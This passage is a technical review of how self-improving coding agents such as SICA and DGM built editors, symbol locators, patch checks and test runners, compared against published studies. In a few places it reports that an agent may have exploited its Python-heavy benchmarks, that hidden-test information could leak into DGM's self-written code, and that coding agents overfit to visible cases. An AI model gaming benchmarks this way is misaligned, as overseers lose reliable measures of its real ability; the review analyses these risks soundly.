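Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) had already run a more controlled experiment of this kind in *SWE-agent*. They argued that language models need software interfaces designed for them, much as programmers benefit from a good code editor. They found that models struggled to make small edits with shell commands alone. `sed` was awkward for changing several lines, and a successful edit usually printed nothing, so the model had to take another step to check the result.

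The SWE-agent harness displays up to 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a particular line. To change the code, it specifies the first and last lines to replace and the new text, and the harness then displays the result. The harness also checks the syntax after every edit. If an edit introduced an error, the harness reverts the edit and shows the model the error, the attempted edit and the original code.

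Yang and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and tested each version with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks.

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| Editor without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No editor | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

The version with no editor is closest to DGM's initial agent, because its main options were to overwrite a file or use a command such as `sed`. It solved 31 tasks, compared with 54 for the complete version. Part of that difference comes from the syntax check, but the editor added 4.7 points even without it. That gain includes any benefit from displaying the result automatically.

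The viewer results support DGM's other addition, `view_range`, which lets the model choose how much of a file to see. Showing the whole file lowered the score by 5.3 points, presumably because most of the text was irrelevant to the task. Showing only 30 lines was also worse than showing 100. But these results come from a 2023 model, and the smaller differences are only 9 to 16 tasks out of 300, so some of them could be due to chance.

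Even with the complete interface, 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full SWE-bench test set included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failed edit.

SWE-agent's editor and DGM's `str_replace` catch different mistakes. With SWE-agent, a model that gives the wrong line numbers can overwrite good code, and the syntax check catches this only if the result is no longer valid Python. String replacement catches many such mistakes before changing the file, but it doesn't check the new text for syntax errors. Most coding agents have since settled on string replacement, according to Zhang, Pei and colleagues.

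## Diffs, choice of edit method and edit checks

SICA also moved away from overwriting whole files, but its new editor chose among several methods, one of which applies a diff, a list of removed and added lines. The most common kind is the unified diff, which the version-control program Git prints by default. For the first half of the Django username fix, it needs only three lines below its header:

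```diff
@@ -9,2 +9,2 @@
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The header shows that the passage starts at line 9 and is two lines long, both before and after the change. A leading space marks an unchanged context line, a minus marks a removed line, and a plus marks an added line. A header and the lines below it form a hunk, and one diff can contain many hunks.

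### How a diff fails

A program that applies a hunk normally goes to the line number in the header and checks that the context lines and removed lines match the file. If the number is slightly off, many programs search nearby and still find the right place. If the model has left out a comment or got a context line wrong, the text matches nowhere and the program rejects the hunk. The line counts in the header can also be wrong, because the model has to write them before the lines they count.

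String replacement fails for fewer reasons than a diff does. It fails when the old text is missing or occurs more than once. A diff can handle repeated text because its line number shows which occurrence to change. *Copy-as-Decode* reports a test with error-free edits in which unified diffs avoided all 11 of string replacement's failures, but their headers took extra tokens.

Applying a diff by line number alone is dangerous. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, wrote a program that did this without checking the surrounding text. Nearly every diff applied, but an automatic code checker found serious damage in the results.

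Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* explains that the model leaves line numbers out of its diffs and the harness treats each hunk as a string replacement. The harness searches for the context and removed lines together, then replaces them with the context and added lines.

### SICA's ten editing changes

Robeyns and colleagues describe each of SICA's changes in a sentence or two, so some of the mechanics must be inferred. The symbol locator is ninth on their list and appeared at iteration 9, which suggests that the list follows the order of the iterations.

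The first change was `SmartEditor`, a tool that picks an editing method based on the kind of edit. Iteration 2 added a quicker way to overwrite a file. Iteration 3 let `SmartEditor` select methods based on diffs and improved its pattern-based editing. Iteration 4 only simplified the tests for the `DiffVerifier` component.

Iteration 6 added an input normaliser that tidied edit requests before the editor carried them out. Iteration 7 added a system to track the state of files, presumably to catch edits that had gone wrong or relied on an outdated copy. Iteration 8 shortened the editing tools' diffs by including fewer context lines.

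At iteration 10 the main agent began to recognise file-editing tasks and route them differently. Iteration 11 added special handling for files above 100 KB (very roughly 2,500 lines of code). To decide how much context a diff needs, iteration 13 used the abstract syntax tree (AST) for Python code and text patterns for other file types. An AST is the tree of functions, classes and expressions that a parser builds from source code.

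The agent also used its new tools to modify itself. In one self-improvement session that Robeyns and colleagues reprint, it built a component called `DiffSummarizer` and successfully made four edits with `diff_patch_edit`, including a correction to a test and an entry in its own change log.

### Results on the file-editing benchmark

The edits in the file-editing benchmark come from consecutive commits in repositories that SWE-bench uses. Robeyns and colleagues left out trivial edits and complete overwrites. The agent receives the target text, so it doesn't have to work out what to change.

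An agent that can only overwrite files can do well if it copies accurately and finishes in time. The initial agent already scored 0.82 out of 1, which left little room for improvement.

| Iteration | Change | File-editing score | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial agent | 0.82 | $1.91 | 130 s |
| 1 | Smart editor | 0.87 | $1.71 | 124 s |
| 2 | Quicker overwrite | 0.92 | $2.45 | 151 s |
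| 3 | Diff-based selection | 0.82 | $1.84 | 127 s |
| 4 | Simpler diff tests | 0.88 | $2.70 | 148 s |
| 5 | Code summariser | 0.89 | $2.17 | 135 s |
| 6 | Input normaliser | 0.96 | $2.21 | 134 s |
| 7 | File-state checks | 0.92 | $2.15 | 135 s |
| 8 | Shorter diff output | 0.93 | $2.03 | 129 s |
| 9 | Symbol locator | 0.88 | $2.03 | 126 s |
| 10 | Routing of editing tasks | 0.87 | $1.77 | 107 s |
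| 11 | 100 KB threshold | 0.89 | $2.25 | 130 s |
| 12 | Hybrid symbol locator | 0.91 | $1.58 | 104 s |
| 13 | AST-based diff reduction | 0.86 | $1.66 | 113 s |
| 14 | Faster symbol locator | 0.94 | $2.20 | 117 s |
| 15 | None listed | 0.91 | $1.70 | 115 s |

The costs and times are averages over all four of SICA's benchmarks, so they reflect much more than editing.

The drop to 0.82 at iteration 3, with diff-based selection, was probably from iteration 1's score of 0.87 rather than from iteration 2's score. SICA always builds on the version with the highest utility, and iteration 2 was slow and expensive. Putting the table's averages into the utility formula gives about 0.56 for iteration 2, compared with 0.59 for the initial agent and 0.60 for iteration 1, which suggests that iteration 3 started from iteration 1. These utilities are approximate because the formula applies to each problem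 separately.

Even a drop of that size may be noise. Iteration 9 added a symbol locator, which had little to do with editing, yet the score fell to 0.88 from between 0.92 and 0.96 in the previous three versions. If such a change can coincide with a fall of at least 0.04, the peak of 0.96 at iteration 6 is weak evidence that the input normaliser helped.

The later refinements had no visible benefit for the score, which averaged 0.89 over iterations 1 to 6 and 0.90 over iterations 7 to 15. They may have made the agent faster, since the average time per problem fell from 134 seconds over iterations 1 to 9 to 114 seconds over iterations 10 to 15. But SICA was also improving its symbol locators during that period, so the speedup can't all be attributed to editing. Average token use was slightly higher in the later iterations, even though two of the editing changes were meant to shorten diffs.

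The first editing tools may have mattered more on SWE-bench Verified. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain there to faster, cheaper editing under a five-minute limit.

### Unified diffs and search-and-replace blocks

SICA changed its editor many times during its run but never tested two editors on otherwise identical agents. Other researchers have compared edit formats while keeping the model fixed.

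In Aider's older experiments, diffs worked better than search-and-replace blocks, a form of string replacement. Models had to move a method out of a class in each of 89 large Python files, a task that led GPT-4 Turbo to write comments such as "add logic here" in place of code. GPT-4 Turbo scored 20% with search-and-replace blocks and 61% with Aider's diffs, which omit line numbers, and the number of tasks with such comments fell from 12 to 4. An earlier GPT-4 model's score rose from 26% to 59%.

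More recent models do better with search and replace when they only have to express a known change. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 real edits in five programming languages. Each model received the old and new code and had to write the difference in a particular format. An answer was correct if applying it produced the new code exactly, apart from blank lines.

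| Model | Unified diff | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 95% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 7% |

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Aider's benchmark largely measured whether the model wrote out all the code, and a format that looks like input for a program seems to have encouraged that. In *Diff-XYZ* the finished code is already in the prompt, much as in SICA's file-editing benchmark, so the tendency to omit code matters less.

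Glukhov and colleagues suggest that search and replace suits stronger models because each replacement stands alone, while a diff has to keep its line counts and context consistent. Removing the line numbers from the diff headers lowered GPT-4.1's result from 81% to 69% and raised Claude 4 Sonnet's from 82% to 83%. The program that applied the diffs ignored the numbers wherever it could, so wrong numbers caused few of the failures. The numbers may have helped some models keep their hunks in order.

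Cheng and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which line numbers alone determined where an edit went. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write edits in different formats, then averaged the share of problems each copy solved across four Python benchmarks, one of which has two stages.

| Format | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete code | 57.1% |
| Unified diff placed by line number | 33.2% |
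| The same, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7% |
| Diff placed by matching text | 54.4% |
| Diff that rewrites whole blocks, such as loops | 56.0% |
| Diff that rewrites whole functions | 57.3% |

The last two formats use an AST to expand each change to a complete unit of code. Aider's experiments also supported larger edits. GPT-4 made 30 to 50% more editing errors when the prompt no longer encouraged it to rewrite whole functions or blocks. Larger hunks contain more text to match, so they are less likely to be applied in the wrong place, and they look more like the ordinary code in a model's training data.

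In practice, developers have also mostly chosen search and replace. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair agent whose developers tried unified diffs and a compact format with line numbers before settling on search and replace. They found the prefixes in unified diffs unnatural for models that had learned mainly from plain code.

### Edits anchored to line hashes

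Both string replacement and diffs placed by matching text require the model to copy existing code. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), Can Bölük tested an edit format that avoids this copying, using a harness he maintains. When the model reads a file, each line comes with its number and a hash, a two- or three-character code computed from the line's content. To change line 2, the model identifies it as, say, `2:f1` and supplies only the new text. If the line has changed since the model read it, the hash will usually no longer match and the harness rejects the edit.

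Bölük planted small bugs in files from React, a JavaScript library, and ran 16 models on 180 repair tasks, three times each. The test compared line hashes with string replacement and the diff-like patch format of OpenAI's Codex. The patch format was the worst for nearly every model, while line hashes matched or beat string replacement for most. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashes. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time, so the patch results depended heavily on whether a model knew OpenAI's notation.

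A smaller test found no advantage over string replacement. nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, used 20 tasks in each of three languages:

| Model | Format | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | String replacement | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| | Line hashes | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | String replacement | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| | Line hashes | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | String replacement | 65% | 75% | 45% |
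| | Line hashes | 50% | 70% | 55% |

One task is worth five points, so most of these differences are only one or two tasks. Gemini's 25-point loss in Python is five tasks, which is harder to dismiss. nwyin also points out that Bölük's harness reported code errors back to the model, which could have interacted with the edit format. Line hashes clearly beat an unfamiliar patch format, but their advantage over string replacement is uncertain.

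### Choosing a method for each edit

If no format is best for every edit, an editor that picks one each time is a sensible idea. Cheng and colleagues reduced the choice to a rule about length. For old code $C$ and new code $C'$, the preferred answer is

$$E = \underset{S \in \{C',\ \mathrm{Diff}(C,C')\}}{\arg\min}\ |S|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of tokens. If the complete new code takes 300 tokens and the diff takes 120, the model should write the diff. The difficulty is that it must choose before it has written either one. A tool that chooses only after the model has supplied a complete file saves no output at all.

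Cheng and colleagues therefore trained models on the shorter version of each example. Their 7-billion-parameter model picked the shorter format 91.0% of the time. GPT-5, with instructions and one example but no special training, did so 56.5% of the time. On 80 longer problems, letting the trained model choose between function-level diffs and complete code used 26% fewer tokens than always writing complete code, with about the same accuracy.

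Zhang, Pei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to make a similar choice, between string replacement and a whole-file rewrite. This is the closest parallel to SICA's smart editor. Qwen3-8B's edit success rate rose by 12.5 percentage points, and it became about as useful an editor as GPT-5 nano. SICA's model had no such training, so how well `SmartEditor` chose depended on the rules the agent wrote for it and the model's judgement.

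Human-written harnesses can also set the edit method for each model in advance. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of 13 coding agents, counts 13 model-specific edit formats in Aider.

### Tolerant matching and checks on edits

The evidence on whether tolerant matching helps, which SICA's input normaliser may have resembled, has changed with the models. When Aider switched off its methods for repairing imperfect diffs, editing errors on an early benchmark increased ninefold. GPT-4 often dropped comments or indentation, which these methods could restore. In nwyin's test, by contrast, a matcher that tolerated differences in spacing was never needed in 114 successful edits and fixed none of the 20 failures. About 11 of the failures contained invented code, and about eight had line numbers copied into the old text. A normaliser that strips line numbers might have fixed those eight, but adjusting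 only the spacing would have fixed at most one failure.

Changing a harness's instructions can also reduce errors. *AT-AT* (2026) applied an automatic tool optimiser to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The accepted version left the editing tool's code unchanged. Its new description included a warning that an edit fails if the old text matches several places, and an instruction to reread the file and copy the exact text after a failed match. SICA's ten editing changes were mostly new code, but a few sentences of instructions might have reduced some of the problems they addressed.

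Stricter checks can prevent damage that tolerant matching would let through. The structural editing tool in *CODESTRUCT* does not save edits that would leave a file with a syntax error. Together with a structural tool for reading code, it cut editing errors per task by 76 to 88% for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-Coder. Their solve rates on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 1.2, 1.6 and 5.0 percentage points, respectively. GPT-5 nano's solve rate rose from 19.6% to 40.4%, mainly because without the tools it had submitted an empty patch on almost half of the tasks.

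*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) found more edits with failed string matches in unsolved tasks than in solved ones, though harder tasks may cause both kinds of failure. Experiments that improve the editor give a better idea of how much failed edits matter. Zhang, Pei and colleagues had the main model describe each edit in plain language, one copy of GPT-5 mini carry it out, and another copy select the code to read. With Kimi K2 as the main model, the share of successful edits rose from 75.6% to 93.9%, but the share of solved tasks rose only from 56.7% to 59.4%. With GPT-5, successful edits rose from 93.4% to 96.9% and solved tasks from 69.9% to 72.0%, while the total cost fell by 17.9%.

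## Finding symbols in a codebase

Before an agent can edit code, it often has to find where a symbol (the name of a function, class or variable) is defined. Agents usually search the text with `grep` or the faster ripgrep, which print every line that contains a given string, and a common name can appear on many lines. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task in which a search for `resolve` returned 83 matches and the agent ended up in an unhelpful file. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, a search for `Grid __init__` returned 47 matches, and the agent missed the class it needed.

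### What an AST locator returns

A short Python file, with line numbers added, shows where the false matches come from:

```text
 1  class Report:
 2      """Subclasses must provide:
 3          def save(self, path)
 4      """
 5
 6  class Draft(Report):
 7      def save(self, path):
 8          write(path, self.text)
 9
10  class Log:
11      def save(self, path):
12          append(path, self.lines)
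13
14  draft = Draft()
15  draft.save("notes.txt")
```

A search for `save` returns lines 3, 7, 11 and 15. Searching for `def save` leaves out the call on line 15 but still returns line 3, which is only documentation.

An AST locator parses the file first. In the resulting tree, line 3 is part of a string and line 15 is a call, so only lines 7 and 11 count as definitions. The core of such a locator takes three lines of Python:

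```python
for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
    if isinstance(node, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.ClassDef)) and node.name == "save":
        print(node.lineno)
```

This prints 7 and 11. If the locator also records the class around each function, it can label the results `Draft.save` and `Log.save`.

It still can't determine which of the two methods line 15 calls. To do that, a program has to infer that `draft` holds a `Draft` object, which may have come from another file. Language servers attempt this inference.

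Text search still has some advantages. It works on error messages, documentation and configuration files. It also works on code with syntax errors, which Python's own parser rejects and which an agent may well have in the middle of an edit.

### SICA's four steps

SICA added its first search tool, `CodeContextSummarizer`, at iteration 5. It used ripgrep to extract and summarise relevant code, which could reduce the need to read whole files. But it was still a text search, so it could return the same false matches.

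At iteration 9 the agent added an AST locator, and at iteration 12 it combined the locator with ripgrep. Ripgrep finds candidates, and the AST locator then checks which of them are definitions. Searching first saves time because parsing is much slower than searching for text. If a repository has 2,000 Python files and only 30 contain the word `save`, the locator can skip the other 1,970. This should miss almost no definitions, since a file that never mentions a name can't contain an ordinary definition of it.

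Iteration 14 parsed only the relevant regions of a file, which is harder to get right. Lines 7 and 8 of the example don't parse on their own because Python rejects code that begins with an indent, and a fragment without line 6 lacks the class name. Robeyns and colleagues describe the change in one sentence, so it is unclear how the agent handled these cases.

### Results on the symbol-location benchmark

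The table groups SICA's symbol-location scores by the newest search tool that the agent had written.

| Iterations | Newest search tool | Scores, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | None beyond the shell | 0.35, 0.32, 0.31, 0.33, 0.31 |
| 5–8 | Code summariser | 0.31, 0.31, 0.35, 0.33 |
| 9–11 | AST locator | 0.40, 0.41, 0.43 |
| 12–13 | Hybrid locator | 0.38, 0.40 |
| 14–15 | Region parsing | 0.34, 0.40 |

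The summariser made no visible difference. The AST locator probably helped, since six of the seven versions from iteration 9 onwards scored higher than all nine earlier versions. SICA's score on SWE-bench Verified also jumped at iteration 9.

The later refinements are harder to judge. The hybrid scored 0.38, and it was probably built on iteration 10, which scored 0.41, rather than on iteration 11, which had the peak score of 0.43. Putting each version's average results into SICA's utility formula gives about 0.67 for iteration 10 and 0.64 for iteration 11. The drop of 0.03 from iteration 10 means little, because the score on the same benchmark rose by 0.04 at iteration 7, which only changed how the agent checked its edits.

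The hybrid saved little time, if that was its purpose. Iteration 12 was the fastest and cheapest version of the run, but iteration 10 was only a little slower and more expensive. Region parsing should have been faster still, but with it the average time was longer and the symbol score was 0.34. The score recovered to 0.40 in iteration 15, which may not have inherited region parsing, because the estimated utilities of iterations 12 and 14 are too close to show which one it started from.

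The faulty targets that Robeyns and colleagues blame for the low scores affect every version, so they don't explain the rise at iteration 9.

The agent's symbol locator worked only on Python, so it would find nothing in a Go or Java project. Robeyns and colleagues suggest that the agent may have exploited the fact that its benchmarks were mostly in Python. When the agent later shortened diffs, it again used ASTs only for Python.

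### Search tools in DGM and later agents

None of the changes that led to DGM's best agents added a symbol locator. All the tool changes in both lineages went into the existing editor. One reason may be that o1, the model that proposed each change, was instructed to describe modifications to existing tools, where those would be enough, instead of suggesting a new tool. The prompt also included a warning that niche tools might need explicit instructions before the agent would use them. Polyglot's mostly single-file exercises gave the agent little reason to search in any case.

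SICA had a benchmark that rewarded locating symbols, so its AST locator is only weak evidence of convergence. DGM had no such locator, which weakens the case further.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent that starts with only a shell and writes its own tools while it works on an issue. One of these, `search_code.py`, searches for text in a chosen folder, skips irrelevant directories and prints the lines around each match. It stops after 20 matches, which keeps the output short but can leave out the symbol's definition. In the Django search for `resolve`, it would have omitted 63 of the 83 matches.

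Another tool, `go_analyzer.py`, finds functions and data structures in Go files. It is closer to a symbol locator, but it uses text patterns instead of an AST. To find a structure called `Stack`, it searches for the text `type Stack struct`, so it would miss the generic form `type Stack[T any] struct` and could match an example in a comment. Xia and colleagues report that the agent used the tool to solve an issue that the best earlier agent had failed to solve.

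The best candidate for a convergent search tool is a text search that returns the surrounding code. SICA's `CodeContextSummarizer` and Live-SWE-agent's `search_code.py` both do this, while only SICA is known to have written an AST locator. Even this match is loose, because Live-SWE-agent's prompt asks for new tools. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Live-SWE-agent mainly reuses these tools within the same issue, so they don't become a lasting part of its harness. Xia and colleagues measured the benefit of tool creation as a whole, so the contribution of the search tools is unknown.

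### Human-designed precedents

People had built structural search into coding agents before SICA did. AutoCodeRover, a repair agent published in 2024, searches code by class and method before attempting a fix. Aider puts a repository map into the prompt that lists important classes and functions with their signatures, so the model has an overview before it searches.

Newer tools return more than a symbol's location. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) tests agents with CodeGraph, an open-source program that indexes symbols using ASTs. For the Django function `json_script`, one command returns its type, location and signature, while others return its source code, its callers and the functions it calls. The agents could still use ordinary shell commands for text that isn't a symbol. The human-designed agent in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive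 Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) also has tools for retrieving symbols and tracing calls. These tools use Tree-sitter, a parsing library that supports many languages, so they aren't limited to Python.

Structural tools can shorten a search. *CODESTRUCT* compares two attempts at a Django task whose fix belongs in a function nested inside a method. The agent located the target in 2 steps and finished in 24 with a tool that retrieves code by its qualified name, such as `QuerySet.delete`, compared with 21 and 54 steps with text tools. This is a single task, picked to illustrate the method.

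### Structural maps compared with text search

Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *How Should Agents See Code?*, giving Anthropic's agent Claude Code different maps of a repository. All the runs used the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The AST map records which definitions each file contains and how they are nested. A combined map adds documentation, calls between functions and imports between files. A query to either map begins with a text search that favours symbol names, then follows the map's links to related code. SICA's hybrid similarly used text search first and structure second.

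The table shows success rates with ordinary search tools and with each map. The last two columns compare the AST map with ordinary search.

| Task | Ordinary search | AST map | Combined map | Change in tokens | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating Linux kernel bugs | 71.7% | 75.7% | 82.9% | −25% | +57% |
| Repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) | 49.0% | 50.6% | 50.6% | −21% | −22% |
| Fixing security flaws | 28.9% | 25.3% | 29.5% | −4% | +151% |
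| Writing tests that reproduce bugs | 44.7% | 45.3% | 47.8% | +6% | +5% |

For the kernel bugs, the agent succeeds if the faulty file is among its ten best guesses. With the combined map, it succeeded on 17 bugs that it missed with ordinary search and failed on none that it had found, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the AST map, it gained 17 bugs but lost 11, which is much weaker evidence of an improvement. Both maps lowered the rate at which the agent ranked the right file first, from 57.2% to 52.6%.

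The AST map's results depended largely on what the bug report said. In all 17 of its successes, the report named or implied the faulty function. In 7 of its 11 losses, the report described a symptom while the fault was in a different file. An AST locator needs a name to look up. SICA's symbol-location benchmark always supplies one, but real bug reports often don't, so the benchmark probably overstates how much the tool helps.

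Knowing how functions are linked can be more useful than knowing where they are. In one kernel bug, copying files to a network drive froze the system, but the fault was two layers down, in the networking code. The agent reached that code using a map of function calls, but with the AST map it stayed in the file-system code. The call map also did best on security flaws, with 34.3%.

Finding the right code doesn't guarantee a good fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, the agent using the AST map failed 24 tasks that had been solved with ordinary search. In 16 of them, it edited the right files but wrote a faulty patch. The map's main benefit on this benchmark was lower token use.

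These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the maps, because Sepidband and colleagues also instructed the agent to use them. Without such an instruction, an agent may ignore a structural tool. When Lin and colleagues offered a call-graph tool as an option on 20 SWE-bench tasks, the agent mostly kept using `grep`.

Their comparison of two complete agents favours text search even more strongly. OpenAI's Codex, which searches text, included every function that needed changing among its top five guesses on 83.2% of 274 SWE-bench Lite tasks. LocAgent, which navigates a graph of the repository, did so on 59.5% with the same model. The agents differ in more than their search tools, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a graph, but Codex's result shows that a strong model can usually find the functions it needs to change with text search.

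Lin and colleagues then kept Codex and added the structural information to the source files. Before each run, a program inserted comments listing, for example, which functions call the one below. An ordinary text search could return these comments along with the code, so the agent didn't have to choose a special tool.

With the comments, Codex's score rose from 83.2% to 85.4%, or six more tasks, and it used about 10% more input tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 61.9% to 63.1%. Adding comments about data flow and configuration as well did not raise the SWE-bench Lite score further, but it increased the extra token use to about 30%.

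Over ten runs on each of 50 SWE-bench Lite tasks, the comments also roughly halved the variation in the agent's score from run to run.

Lin and colleagues tested whether locating functions more accurately leads to better repairs. They took the 80 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which the two versions had picked different functions and gave each version's picks to the same repair agent. The agent fixed 38 tasks with the original version's picks, and those 38 plus 10 more with the picks made using the comments. If the other 420 tasks came out the same either way, the comments would raise the repair rate on the full benchmark by about two percentage points.

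## Running tests and checking a patch before submission

An agent that finds the right function can still write a faulty fix, and a benchmark's hidden tests grade the patch only after the agent has submitted it. A harness can look for mistakes before then in four ways. For the Django username fix, it could do the following:

- Run the project's existing tests. Django's own tests would show whether the new patterns reject usernames that used to work. They also passed on the faulty code, so they can't show that the bug is gone.
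- Write a new test. A reproduction test, as *DPIAgent* (2026) describes it, fails on the current code and passes once the issue is resolved. Here it would try a username that ends in a line break.
- Turn the test output into a report that lists which tests failed and why, so that the model doesn't have to search through pages of text.
- Check the form of the patch without running anything, for example by confirming that it changes the project's own code.

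SICA's published changes include no tools for running tests or checking a patch. In its SWE-bench run, DGM started by adding a check on the form of the patch, and in its Polyglot run it built a test runner and a report.

### The patch check on SWE-bench

The first change Zhang and colleagues list for their best SWE-bench agent is a function called `is_patch_valid`. It processes the patch, which is stored as a diff, in three steps.

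1. It rejects a patch that is empty or contains only spaces and line breaks.
2. It collects the names of the changed files from the diff's header lines. Deleted files don't appear there under their own names, so the function rejects a patch that only deletes files.
3. It sets aside every file whose path starts with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. If no other file remains, it rejects the patch.

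After a rejection, the harness restores the original code and starts a new conversation, up to three attempts in total. The new prompt includes a note that earlier attempts either produced nothing or changed only tests, and an instruction to change the source code. The note doesn't specify which happened, although the function returns the reason. If the third patch also fails the check, the harness leaves it in place.

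The check catches patches that are almost certain to fail. A patch that leaves the source unchanged can't pass SWE-bench's hidden tests, and another attempt takes only time and money. How much the check helps depends on how often the model makes such mistakes. Empty patches were a common failure for GPT-5 nano in the *CODESTRUCT* experiment, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced them.

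Most wrong patches pass the check. It accepts a change to the wrong function, a fix with faulty logic or a patch that only adds a comment. It also accepts a leftover script such as `reproduce.py`, because it counts any file that doesn't look like a test as source code.

The rule for recognising tests is also too narrow. It works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder, but Astropy keeps its tests inside the package, so the function treats files such as `astropy/io/fits/tests/test_table.py` as source code. Astropy supplies 22 of the 200 tasks in DGM's largest evaluation. The agent wrote five tests for its new function, but the test files they used all followed the layout of its own repository, which also has a top-level `tests` folder.

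A later self-modification ran regression tests on each patch that passed the check, using functions from the starting code. Those functions appear to prompt a model to run the tests and then build a report from the conversation. The harness tests the chosen patch again at the end but only logs the score.

### The test runner on Polyglot

In the Polyglot run, the agent wrote a method that runs the supplied test commands for the exercise's language. The method saves all their output and stops at the first command that returns an error code. If none does, the attempt counts as passing. The method has no time limit, so a solution with an endless loop would hang it until something outside the method stopped the task.

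The method also counts strings in the output. Each "PASS" or "ok" adds a pass, each "FAIL" or "not ok" adds a failure, and each "ERROR" or "panic:" adds an error. Since "not ok" contains "ok", it counts as both a failure and a pass. Other words that contain "ok", such as "token", also add passes, as does the name of one Polyglot exercise, `book-store`.

Whether an attempt passes depends on the error codes, so these miscounts can't turn a failing attempt into a passing one. They can still mislead the model when it reads the results and affect which of several passing attempts the harness chooses. In a code comment, the agent described the counting as a simple example and suggested more sophisticated parsing.

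### The extended test report

A later self-modification added that parsing. The new code has separate rules for Python, JavaScript and Rust, but it still uses the old word count for C++, Go and Java, and for any other output in which the new rules match nothing.

Tracing a few typical lines through the code shows that the new rules have faults of their own:

| Language | Line of output | What the code records |
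|---|---|---|
| Python | `bank_test.py::BankTest::test_deposit PASSED` | A pass for `BankTest`, which the next test in that class overwrites |
| Rust | `test test_deposit ... ok` | A pass for a test with no name |
| Rust | `test result: ok. 0 passed; 0 failed` | One pass, if no tests ran |

The last case could easily arise because the benchmark withholds its own tests, so the runner depends on whatever tests the project contains or the model writes. If there are none, the usual test commands for Rust and Go finish without an error, and the attempt counts as a success. Python's pytest returns an error code when it finds no tests, so the attempt counts as a failure.

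The report gives the running time, the pass rate, the result of each test and up to five error messages. This improves on the first version, which kept only lines containing "PASS", "FAIL" or "ERROR" and therefore often dropped the line with the expected and actual values. For Python, however, the code takes the next line of output as the error message, even if that line is unrelated to the error.

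The report also compares the latest attempt with the first, listing how many more tests pass and how many fewer fail. This comparison is only meaningful if both attempts were run on the same tests. If the model writes new tests each time, more tests may pass only because there are more of them.

The report ends with stock advice for the next attempt, which is to fix runtime errors before failing tests and to revert some of the recent changes if fewer tests pass than in the previous attempt. But the harness has already restored the original code by then, so the model has nothing to revert. It also has no record of what it changed, because the prompt includes the earlier test results but not the earlier patch.

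### Hidden tests and the diagnosing model

DGM's agents never received the hidden tests or their results while working on a task. *TDFlow* (2025), by contrast, gives its system the human-written tests because it studies how well a system can write code to satisfy them.

In DGM, o1 read the hidden tests when it diagnosed a failed SWE-bench task, so information from the tests could end up in the agent's code and affect later attempts at the same tasks. This would be overfitting, because the agent's score would rise without it getting any better at fixing unfamiliar bugs.

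The crudest form would be to store answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it, and the instructions to o1 forbade improvements specific to one issue or repository. Stored answers are also unlikely to explain a gain this large. The best agent's lineage has six published changes. If each came from one failed task, stored answers could explain at most 6 of the 200 tasks, or 3 of the 30 points gained.

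A feature can also look general but happen to suit the benchmark. The patch check may be an example, since its test paths fit Django and Sphinx but not astropy. They also fit the agent's own repository, so the hidden tests may not have influenced the choice of paths. A search for stored answers wouldn't find this kind of overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues also reply that the improvements carry over to other models and benchmarks. The result for other models is inconclusive because those models attempted the same SWE-bench tasks, and a stored answer would help any of them. The SWE-bench agent's gain on Polyglot is much stronger evidence, but transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the best Polyglot agent raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

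Later work suggests that the diagnosing model doesn't need the hidden tests. *Mendel Gödel Machine* withheld them and their detailed results throughout evolution, though it still used whether each attempt succeeded to guide the search. Its agent improved from 68.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A harness that evolved on Polyglot also raised the score on a set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks from 16.7% to 26.7%. Under the same restriction, a harness produced by the older HGM method fell to 13.3% on those tasks, so withholding the tests doesn't guarantee that improvements will transfer.

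Coding agents can also overfit to visible examples. *AgentSWE* (2026) asks coding agents to build, edit or optimise other agents, then grades the results on unseen cases. The coding agents often overfitted to the cases they could see. On the optimisation tasks, none closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average.

### Evidence on agent-written tests

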